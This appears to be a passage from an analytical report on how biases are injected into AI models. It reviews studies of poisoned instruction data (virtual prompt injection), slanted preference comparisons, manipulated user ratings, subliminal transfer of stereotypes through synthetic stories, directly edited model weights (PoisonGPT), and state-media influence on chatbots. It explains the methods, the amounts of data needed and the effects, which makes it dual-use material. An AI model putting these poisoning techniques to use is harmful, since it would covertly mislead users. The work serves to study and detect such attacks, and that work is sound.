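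### Whether openly required bias is a threat

China's rules are public, and the companies that follow them are obeying domestic law, which is some reason to leave them out of a threat model. Banerjee and Aarne also rank systematic ideological bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because ordinary tests detect it fairly easily.

One definition of an attack on a model's integrity covers secret or unauthorised changes. A change that the law requires and the company's managers approve is authorised, but it can still be partly secret. China's rule that a model must uphold core socialist values is public, while the company's test questions, keyword lists and the answers it trained into the model are normally private. A user in Brazil may not know about the rule, or may be using a shop's assistant without any indication that it runs on a Chinese model.

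It therefore makes sense to include the case where a government wants the bias and the provider injects it. To protect themselves, users need to know which model a product contains and which state's rules shaped that model. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government requests at every stage, including training, and to tell users when a legal restriction or official pressure has affected an answer.

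This kind of disclosure would work best for formal orders. An official can also phone a company and ask that its model give a particular answer on some subject, and an outsider who noticed the result would probably attribute it to the published rules.

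## Suppliers of data and altered models

A model can acquire a bias that neither its developer nor any government wanted. Developers buy example answers, pay people to compare answers, collect ratings from users, download datasets and build on models that others have trained. Anyone who supplies this material could put a bias into it. These suppliers differ from people who merely publish web pages because the developer has chosen to use their work and often pays for it.

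How much a supplier can change depends on what it provides:

| Supplier | What the supplier controls | What the supplier does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | The answers or comparisons in their own tasks | Other annotators' work, the training |
| Data vendor | A whole batch of data and the choice of annotators | Other vendors' data, the training |
| Producer of synthetic text | Every example in its dataset | What the developer mixes in, the training |
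| User who rates answers | Their own requests and ratings | The exact wording of the answers, other users' ratings |
| Publisher of an open-weight model | All the weights | Changes that others make after downloading it |

Annotators write or compare answers for training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they work inside managed production systems, often as crowdworkers or contractors. The publisher of an altered model has the most control, since it can do anything a company can do to its own model, but it has to persuade someone to download the result.

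### Slanted example answers

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tested how far a supplier of example answers could change a model's answers on chosen topics. Their adversary either publishes a poisoned dataset and promotes it until a developer adopts it, or provides an annotation service. It can add a small number of examples but controls neither the training nor the finished product.

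In virtual prompt injection (VPI), the adversary wants the trained model to answer questions on a chosen topic as if each one ended with an instruction such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." Nobody types this instruction, so a tester will not find it in the system prompt. Das and colleagues later tested VPI in the case of a company that controls all of its own fine-tuning.

The main tests used Alpaca 7B, a small model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning Llama on 52,000 example answers written by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. For each topic, Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of the examples, or 1%, with slanted ones. They had the same OpenAI model write the slanted answers, instructing it to make them subtly more negative or positive where appropriate. ChatGPT then rated the sentiment of Alpaca's answers to 200 new questions about each topic.

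The table gives the share of answers with the intended sentiment. The last column shows how often the OpenAI model produced that sentiment when it received the instruction openly.

| Topic | Direction | Untouched Alpaca | Poisoned Alpaca | Instructed OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Negative | 0% | 44.5% | 44% |
| OpenAI | Negative | 6% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | Negative | 10% | 32% | 34% |
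| Joe Biden | Positive | 82.5% | 93% | 98% |
| OpenAI | Positive | 82% | 97% | 97.5% |
| Abortion | Positive | 35.5% | 73% | 83.5% |

Negative answers about OpenAI rose by 66 percentage points, three times as much as those about abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pre-training explains the difference. People have argued about abortion for decades, so the model had learned from a great deal of text about it, whereas OpenAI was a fairly recent subject.

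The last column suggests a more direct cause. The OpenAI model wrote the poisoned examples, and even when explicitly told to be negative, it gave negative answers about abortion only 34% of the time. The poisoned Alpaca came within five points of the OpenAI model on all three topics, so it may have learned as much negativity as the examples contained. This doesn't explain why the OpenAI model was so much more negative about OpenAI than about abortion. Pre-training could be part of the reason.

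Abortion was not a hard topic to bias in the positive direction. Positive answers about it rose by 37.5 points, more than for Biden or OpenAI, because the unaltered model already gave positive answers about those two more than 80% of the time.

Far fewer than 520 poisoned examples had an effect. With 52, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 26, 26% were. Using more than 520 made no difference. Some of the test questions asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements, and a negative answer to those would have been obviously bad.

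A few poisoned examples were enough partly because Alpaca's original data contained only seven instructions that mentioned Biden, leaving little to counteract them. When the researchers mixed in as many ordinary answers about Biden as slanted ones, the share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 21.5%. An adversary would therefore do best with a topic that rarely appears in the rest of the data, such as a candidate in a local election or a small bicycle maker like Veldra.

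The bias mostly affected only its target. After the attack on Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%. The largest spillover in these tests was from OpenAI to its competitor DeepMind, for which negative answers rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. Even that was much less than in the Stable Diffusion experiment, where the word "professor" alone produced almost the full effect. Testers who checked the model on politicians in general could easily miss the bias against Biden.

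They might notice that the answers had become worse. GPT-4 rated the quality of answers about Biden at 7.3 out of 10 before the attack and 5.3 after it, while quality on general questions hardly changed. The researchers read some of the answers and found the bias hard to recognise without consulting other sources.

Using a larger model did not protect against poisoning. In a separate series of experiments, with a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, the poisoned 7-billion-weight model gave negative answers about abortion 16% of the time, and the 65-billion-weight model did so 28% of the time. Yan and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then gave negative answers about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean version.

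All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. The 52,000 examples were all of Alpaca's fine-tuning data, whereas a commercial developer combines material from many sources and trains the model further on people's preferences. The same 520 examples would probably have less influence on a commercial model, particularly on its output about a famous politician, because the developer already has plenty of data about that person.

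The developer might also filter out the biased examples. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT score every training example for accuracy and kept only those with high scores. The filter left about three of the 520 examples that criticised OpenAI, but about 106 of those that praised Biden. It also discarded 82% of the whole dataset, most of it harmless.

### Comparisons by annotators

After training a model on example answers, many developers use preference training, in which annotators mark the better of two answers to the same question. An annotator can try to bias the model without writing anything, by consistently choosing the answer that favours a certain party or product.

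*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, in which an annotator deliberately marks the worse answer as the better one. *PoisonBench* (2024) covers a case closer to bias injection. Its poisoned comparisons teach a model to bring chosen content, such as the name "Tesla", into its answers. The example answers from the earlier stage stay clean, so a developer who checked only those would find nothing. Even small amounts of poisoned comparisons changed the models' behaviour, according to the summary in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*

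*SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to plant a harmful backdoor. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that would be 500, which one annotator could supply. The figure may not apply to political slant, since planting a backdoor that makes a model behave harmfully is a different aim.

A data vendor can bias a model more subtly by choosing whose work to include. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets. The majority verdict on whether the content was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

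Nobody in that study was trying to bias a model, but a vendor could deliver a slanted dataset by choosing annotators for their opinions. Every rating could be sincere, so the developer could interview the annotators and find nobody who had lied. Ghafouri and colleagues selected by consistency rather than opinion, so their figures do not show how far a vendor could push the ratings in a chosen direction.

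### Ratings by ordinary users

Providers that train on users' "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" ratings have had reasons to consider this safe. A single user's ratings are far outnumbered by everyone else's, and users cannot write the answers they rate. Many researchers also thought that training on preferences changed a model's tone and style but not its factual knowledge.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on all three. The researchers simulated a user who can only send requests and rate the answers. The user phrases requests so that the model sometimes produces a false statement, then rewards it with a good rating. After training on these ratings, the model repeated the false claims in other contexts. A few hundred interactions were enough to insert facts about invented creatures and false financial news, and to make a model write less secure computer code.

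The main tests used a model with 7 billion weights and a training set of 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which came from the adversary. A popular chatbot collects far more ratings, so one person would supply only a tiny fraction. A coordinated group, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, would have a better chance. Hillel and colleagues did not test a slant on a person or party, which may be harder or easier to plant than an invented fact.

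The researchers got their highest figures by placing the poisoned samples directly in the training data, which ordinary users cannot do. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. The test was meant to find an upper limit, and it showed that training on preferences can change a model's factual claims with little effect on its general knowledge score, which fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

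User feedback can also distort a model without any adversary. As an example of the risks of learning from users' ratings, Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

### Stories and code that carry a bias

Unlike an annotator's slanted answer, which a careful reader could find, synthetic text can carry a bias without mentioning its subject. Earlier research on this effect, known as subliminal learning, showed that sequences of numbers can pass an arbitrary trait, such as a liking for owls, from one model to another. In August 2026, Cho and colleagues, mostly at the South Korean university KAIST, published tests of whether social prejudices can pass between models in the same way.

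Researchers weakened the safety training of a "teacher" model and presented a stereotype to it as fact. The teacher then wrote short stories, computer code and solutions to math problems. Filters removed every text that referred to the stereotyped group, even indirectly. The researchers trained ordinary "student" models on the remaining texts, using at most 3,700 stories for each bias.

To measure the result, they used a benchmark of questions that nobody can answer from the information given. A question might describe two people and ask which of them planted a bomb. The only correct answer is that it is unknown. The score combines how often the model picks the stereotyped answer with how often it fails to recognise that the question has no answer:

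*bias score = tendency towards the stereotype × (1 − accuracy) × 100*

A model with a tendency of 0.5 that correctly answers "unknown" 40% of the time would score 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30, so the points are not percentages of answers.

The table gives the change in score after training on stories from a teacher with an anti-Muslim stereotype.

| Student model | Muslims | Average of other religious groups and atheists |
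|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +31.7 | −3.0 |
| Mistral-7B | +35.4 | +2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +22.0 | +5.0 |

In all three models, the bias affected the targeted group more than other groups, though the difference was smaller for some stereotypes than for others. When the researchers targeted men's supposed talent for leadership, Llama's score rose by 16.0 points for men and by an average of 8.4 for the other groups. Code carried less bias than stories, with an average rise of 7.9 points across the three models and four stereotypes. Mathematics carried practically none, perhaps because a correct solution leaves the writer few choices.

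The student models' free-text answers were also biased. GPT-4o judged 18.8% of the original Llama's answers to be biased against poor people, and that share rose by 61.6 percentage points after training on stories from a teacher model whose output stereotyped poor people as lazy. The rise was 49.6 points for the racial stereotype and 26.4 points for the religious one.

The test questions do not always match the planted stereotype. For the claim that Black people are athletic, the sample question asks who probably committed a crime. A higher score on such a question indicates more prejudice against the group, which is arguably worse, but it is poor evidence that the model learned the planted claim.

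#### Old stereotypes and new ones

Cho and colleagues also tried to plant the opposite of each stereotype, for example that poor people are diligent. The share of answers with the planted bias rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points. They take even this small rise as evidence that the method adds a new bias rather than just bringing out one the model already had.

The method worked about ten times better when it pushed toward a common prejudice, so existing stereotypes probably account for much of its strength. A supplier who wanted to spread an unusual belief, or promote a brand the model had little information about, might achieve very little with stories that never mention the belief or brand.

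#### Effects on general ability

Cho and colleagues report almost no loss of general ability. Changes on tests of science, mathematics and programming ranged from −0.12 to +0.05, which they describe as percentage points. That unit is doubtful because the programming test has just under 1,000 problems. One extra mistake would lower the score by at least 0.1 percentage points, yet the paper reports a change of only 0.03. If the figures are fractions, Llama lost 12 percentage points on the science test, which a developer would probably notice.

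#### The same family of models

The students' bias rose much more when the teacher was based on the same model as the student. Averaged over the four stereotypes, Mistral's bias rose by 19.3 points with stories from a Mistral teacher but by 6.6 with stories from a Llama teacher. OLMo's rose by 13.5 points with stories from a teacher in its own family and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. The anti-Muslim bias still passed from Llama to Mistral. The paper reports a rise of 23.17 points, but it gives the same figure for a different student, so one of them may be a mistake.

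A likely explanation is that related models represent text in similar ways. A story by a biased teacher contains many small word choices that the stereotype makes slightly more probable. A model of the same family can associate these choices with the stereotype, and training on thousands of stories adds up their effects. A model of another family may not make that association, and human readers cannot notice the choices.

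A supplier therefore needs to know which model the customer will train. This is easy to guess if the customer fine-tunes a popular open-weight model, and hard if the customer has built its own. The supplier also has to tamper with the teacher. When an ordinary teacher wrote the stories, the student's average bias fell slightly, so a company that buys synthetic text from an honest supplier has little reason to fear this effect.

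Customers can search for the hidden signal in the data before training. For each text, they ask a model how probable it is with and without the suspected stereotype:

*shift = log P(text | request and stereotype) − log P(text | request)*

If the average shift is much larger than for 20 neutral control sentences, the dataset is suspect. This check flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six datasets with the anti-Muslim stereotype, but only one of six with the stereotype about men. It also works only if the customer tests for the stereotype the dataset contains, and few customers would test for a bias unrelated to the dataset's subject, such as an opinion on bicycles in a collection of love stories.

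### Features that occur together

A company that buys a dataset may count the features in it, such as how many people in a collection of pictures are women or wear glasses. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* describes an attack in which the adversary changes how often two features occur together but leaves the count of each feature unchanged.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pictures of cyclists, of whom 200 ride a Veldra and 500 are smiling. At first, Veldra riders smile as often as other cyclists. Veldra's marketing manager then replaces 80 pictures of unsmiling Veldra riders with smiling ones, and 80 pictures of other smiling cyclists with unsmiling ones. The table gives the number of pictures of each kind before and after.

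| | Smiling | Not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veldra | 100 → 180 | 100 → 20 | 200 |
| Other bicycle | 400 → 320 | 400 → 480 | 800 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The totals are the same as before, but 90% of Veldra riders now smile, compared with 40% of other cyclists. The correlation between riding a Veldra and smiling, on a scale from −1 to 1, has risen from 0 to 0.4. An image generator trained on these pictures should learn to depict Veldra riders as happy.

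To find this, the buyer has to count how often each pair of features occurs together, and 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs. The buyer also needs to know what counts to expect, since many features go together for innocent reasons. An adversary can choose features for which the dataset has no labels.

The experiments used two image generators and two datasets, one of celebrity portraits and one of food pictures. For each set-up, the researchers trained ten models on clean data and ten on poisoned data. Poisoning raised the correlation between an open mouth and lipstick from 0.13 to 0.48 in one generator trained on portraits, and from 0.02 to 0.20 in the other. The weakest result was for olive oil and eggs in the food pictures, where the correlation rose only from −0.14 to −0.12. The frequency of the individual features did not change significantly, and the generated pictures looked no worse.

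But the attack needs a lot of data. When the researchers varied the adversary's share of the portraits, the effect became statistically significant only above about 10%. In their worked example of the strongest possible attack, they replaced 70,170 pictures, or 58% of the training set. An annotator or a small contributor could not do this, but whoever compiles the whole dataset could. The adversary needs to know the dataset in detail but nothing about the model or its training.

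### Altered models

A supplier can also deliver a finished model that has been altered. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security published an altered copy of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI. *PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin) describes how the company edited one fact directly in the weights, without any training data. When asked who first set foot on the Moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions normally.

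The company uploaded its copy to Hugging Face, a website where people share models, under the name EleuterAI, which drops the "h" from EleutherAI. According to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The page did not reveal that the model spread a falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the model after the company announced what it had done.

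Huynh and Hardouin argue that standard tests would not catch such a model. Its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1%. But ToxiGen tests for hateful language, so it was unlikely to detect an error about the Moon, while a simple history quiz would have. Mithril Security was also advertising a product that would certify where a model came from, so it had an interest in making the danger look large. Its experiment shows how easily someone can edit a model and upload it under a misleading name, but not how many people would download the model by mistake.

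A single false fact is also a narrow kind of bias. By 2025, researchers could give a copied image generator a general slant without changing its original weights. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, added a small module between the part of the system that reads the user's prompt and the part that draws the picture. The module shifts the numerical form of every prompt a little in a chosen direction:

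*altered prompt = user's prompt + shift adjusted to that prompt*

With a shift towards gloom, the picture still shows what the user asked for, but a face may look more serious or the background darker. The shift uses no trigger and adds no fixed feature such as a top hat. The researchers made similar modules for cultural and religious slants.

They used LLaVA, the vision-language model from the Stable Diffusion experiment, to compare altered pictures with the originals. It rated 80.2% of the altered pictures as more negative. When it compared two unaltered pictures, it rated one as more negative in 14.4% of cases. The researchers had trained the module only on prompts about people, but the module also darkened pictures of animals and landscapes.

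Huang and colleagues then showed 24 people pairs of pictures, one altered and one original. When asked which was more negative, participants chose the altered picture 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%. When asked which one probably contained an implanted bias, they chose the altered picture 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%, and were otherwise unsure. They could see the difference in mood but did not recognise it as tampering. Real users would have no original for comparison. Nobody measured how the participants felt, although the paper describes them as experiencing negative emotions.

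According to Huang and colleagues, an insider, a provider or someone who shares an altered model could install the module. A provider could switch it on only for customers in certain places, leaving other customers' pictures unchanged. The person who shares a model has a harder task because the module is an extra component, which anyone can find by comparing the downloaded system with the original.

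#### What model platforms check

Hugging Face lets only an organisation's administrators upload models under its name, as Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge. This prevents someone from replacing EleutherAI's real model, but not from registering a similar name. After the experiment, a Hugging Face spokesperson agreed that models need closer scrutiny and recommended safer file formats, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*. The platform also scans uploads for malicious code.

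Safer file formats and code scans protect the computer that runs a model from malicious code. They do not detect an altered fact or a political slant, because these are stored in the model's ordinary weights. A platform could question every model before publishing it, but it would have to guess which of many facts and opinions someone might have changed, and decide which opinions to reject.

Even complete openness about a model's training would not prove that the published weights came from it. Huynh and Hardouin point out that small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to retrain a model and get exactly the same weights, and that retraining a large model would often cost too much. A publisher could therefore release clean data and code with weights that came from somewhere else.

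## Writers of the public web

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence a model without dealing with its developer, but cannot control whether the text ends up in the training data.

Writers can improve their odds by publishing a great deal, as governments that control their country's media already do. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) reports six studies of how such text affects chatbots, five on China and one comparing 37 other countries. Most of the models are American, so the rules that bind Chinese companies do not explain the results.

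### Chinese state text in an open dataset

The researchers used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the central government, and the other has 198,872 news articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

In their first study, the researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Chinese part of CulturaX has about 189 million documents. They compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the two collections and scored the overlap from 0 (none in common) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions). They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, because the menus and advertisements on a web page lower the score of a copied article.

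About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents a model could learn from, or 1.64%, shared long passages with text that the state had written or selected. The rate was about the same for pages that mentioned soccer or the weather. For pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

The article finds 41 times as many documents matching state text as pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site. That comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of state text on any website but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for Wikipedia text elsewhere, the ratio fell to 12.

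Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who excluded the known sites would still collect most of the documents.

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so for the second study the researchers tested whether five models from these companies had memorised the text. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were highly typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

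A model is unlikely to reproduce such phrases unless they were in its training data. But the percentages do not measure the share of state text in that data, because the researchers picked phrases that a model would be especially likely to memorise. Memorising a phrase also does not necessarily make a model's answers favour the view expressed in it.

### Training a small model on state news

In the third study the researchers changed what a model learned from, which makes it the only one of the six with direct causal evidence. They used Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They continued its pre-training on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one kind:

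- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX that matched neither group

Each version then received the same fine-tuning in English so that it could answer questions. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared the version's answer with that of a Llama model that had received only the fine-tuning, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra documents had no effect, GPT-4o should pick each model's answer half the time.

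After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the smallest number tested, the model won almost 80% of the comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. All three kinds of document made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. Since the other state news covered similar events, neither the language nor the subject can fully explain the difference.

The table summarises how the models answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese.

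| Extra training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the government concentrates power |
| 64,000 ordinary web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted state news articles | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| 64,000 scripted articles | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy |

These are single answers that Waight and colleagues chose as an illustration. The win rate is also limited, because it counts a slightly warmer answer the same as a complete reversal.

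Training on the scripted articles also changed answers in other languages, including English. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. A model trained on slanted Chinese text could therefore repeat some of the slant to people who don't read Chinese.

The researchers present this as a plausible mechanism, not a copy of how companies train their models. They trained Llama on the state news last, and models tend to retain recent training material better. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other words, many of them in Chinese. A repeat with the newer Llama 3.1 at least makes it less likely that the result depended on one old model.

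### The same questions in Chinese and English

A model relies more on text in the language of the question. If Chinese state media have influenced a commercial model, the model should therefore describe China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. The fourth study tested this on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The researchers asked the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that the judges could not tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, and on average 75.3% of them thought the answer to the question asked in Chinese was more favourable to China. On questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the model did not simply give more positive answers in Chinese.

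Language models judged the answers in a wider comparison. The table shows how often they preferred the answer to the Chinese-language question on topics about China.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The gap was larger in the more capable model from each company. Some models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. A judge from the same company scored each model's answers, which could have distorted the scores, but a correction based on human judgements changed them little.

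In the fifth study, the researchers replaced their own questions with questions people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

In a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT from WildChat, half were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a work document, and only 30% were for information or opinions. A student who hands in such an essay passes any slant in it on to a reader who may not know that a chatbot wrote it.

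In both studies, the researchers changed only the language of the question, so they can show that language affected the answer, but not which Chinese text was responsible. The difference could come from Chinese writers who praise their government without being given a script, or from companies post-training their models differently in different languages.

The choice of developer also seems to matter a lot. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese. An American company's model may absorb some of the Chinese government's views from the web, but R1's developer also trained it to give stock political replies.

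### Thirty-seven other countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. At least 70% of the speakers of each country's official language live in that country, so its own media probably wrote much of a model's training text in that language. The researchers asked four commercial models about 134 questions on each country, in both its language and English, and compared the results with the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index.

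The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its national language than in English. For the countries with the freest media, answers in the national language differed little from those in English or were slightly less favourable. The trend held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison, but it did not extend to questions about the United States and China in the same languages.

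This is still a correlation across countries that differ in many ways. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online or fewer exiles writing about them. Some governments punish citizens who criticise them, which keeps criticism off the web. In that case state control would still be the cause, but the state would have influenced the model by suppressing other people's text rather than adding its own.

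The audits tested models from 2023 and 2024, although two of the studies ran in early 2025. Solomon Messing, a co-author of Waight and colleagues, repeated the memorisation, China and cross-country tests on current models for the study's companion website. All of the models still gave more favourable answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

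The newer models also completed many more of the state phrases, but larger models generally memorise more of their training data, so this alone doesn't show that state media influence them more. The continuing gap between languages is better evidence that two years of development have not removed the effect.

### A by-product of domestic propaganda

Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. Chinese newspapers had been printing scripted articles for their human readers for years before ChatGPT existed. Bias injection requires someone to intend the change in the model, so this case does not qualify on the available evidence. It is closer to the club of cycling enthusiasts who fill the web with praise of Veldra, although the Chinese state can also silence people who disagree with it.

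An official who learned of the Nature study might keep the scripts going partly for their effect on chatbots. This would change the intention behind the articles, but not their text or which crawlers collect them.

Governments also have an advantage over independent publishers in getting their text into training data. State outlets depend less on subscriptions and often leave their articles free to read. Many newspapers charge readers, and some, including the New York Times, have sued to keep AI companies from using their work. As crawlers lose access to more independent journalism, the share of state text can grow even if the state publishes nothing extra.

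The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a lot, repeats the same wording and uses a language that few people outside its country speak. An institution doesn't have to be a government to meet these conditions. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules, the researchers found signs that public health authorities influence models in the same way. That influence may well be useful, since a parent in Estonia who asks in Estonian probably wants the Estonian schedule.

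### The Pravda network

Evidence of intent is stronger for Russia. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unconnected with the newspaper of that name. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites, which copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write no original articles.

The sites have published millions of articles, but counts differ. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, report 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, from DFRLab, a group that investigates online influence campaigns, counts 3.7 million in total, including 394,400 aimed at France and 376,700 at Germany. DFRLab left some of the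 Ukrainian sites out of its data, which may explain part of the difference.

Output may have fallen since then. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, found that the German site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, an average of over 700 a day, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz. In June 2026 it published only about 100 a day.

#### Who the articles are for

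The sites attract few human readers, which led the American Sunlight Project, a US group, to suggest in February 2025 that they were meant for chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". Its researchers write only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. A network that reposts everything automatically might also simply be bad at attracting readers.

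Sadeghi and Blachez are more certain. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". One enthusiast's speech is good evidence that the idea was circulating, but it does not establish why someone else built the sites.

Leaked documents from another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, are more direct evidence. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes the agency's plans for imitation encyclopaedias, news outlets and think tanks to influence both people and chatbots. According to Zaikova's summary of the report in *Bloomberg*, the leak contains 73 documents from 2023 to 2026, and one of the planned encyclopaedias was for Armenia. Armenian would suit the purpose because there is little text in the language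 to compete with a new encyclopaedia.

A similar project targets Germany. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) relays a report by the news site t-online on secret documents from an organisation working for the Kremlin. The organisation was building a false German Wikipedia that chatbots were supposed to draw on. It has more than 200,000 pages so far, with 500 more planned each month.

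These documents show what the organisers wanted, but not whether they achieved it. A contractor that depends on government funding has a strong incentive to promise influence over AI, whether or not its web pages have any effect.

#### NewsGuard's test and the reply to it

In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the Pravda network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. Many news reports treated the result as proof that Russian propaganda had infected the models.

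In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, almost all of them from Copilot, but only four used a Pravda link to support the false claim.

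The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the gap between 5% and 33%. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The Decoder's breakdown separates repeated claims from debunked ones, which at least partly answers the last criticism.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard and five were about similarly narrow stories, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. All 34 citations came in response to these ten questions, and none in response to the other three, which were about well-known falsehoods that reputable media had debunked.

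This is convincing evidence that an ordinary user will rarely encounter Pravda's articles in a chatbot's answer. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because the two explanations are compatible. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a story would do well to choose or invent a subject that nobody else has written about, and the manipulation would then work because of this void.

A void does not always close once better sources appear. Klein's *Russische Propaganda vergiftet Sprachmodelle* describes how the German broadcaster ZDF tested ten chatbots with one of NewsGuard's questions, about a faked video of Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Trump. Only six answered correctly, weeks after many reports had exposed the fake.

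NDR's result in 2026 was close to that of Alyukov and colleagues. Chatbots cited the network in two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz. With so few queries, the true share for questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Because the questions differed, it is also impossible to tell from the low count whether chatbots have become better at avoiding the sites.

### Text found by search and text learned in training

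None of these tests shows that Pravda's articles changed a model's weights. The chatbots could search the web, and a chatbot that links to a Pravda article most likely found it that way. NewsGuard itself says in its summary that the network infiltrates the chatbots' "retrieved data", which fits search better than training. If the articles did come from search, a provider could stop the citations by blocking the sites in its search results.

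Later findings also concern search. In July 2026, the Berlin organisation ADI published an analysis of the sources that chatbots use for news. TVN24's *Chatboty pod lupą. Claude miał podawać rosyjskie fake newsy* reports that Claude sometimes drew on Pravda sites and presented them alongside ordinary news. ADI also found that, for German queries, ChatGPT cited the newspaper Die Welt almost five times as often as any other source. ADI attributes this to a partnership between OpenAI and the paper's owner, Axel Springer. If so, the partnership increased Die Welt's visibility more than publishing hundreds of thousands of German articles increased Pravda's.

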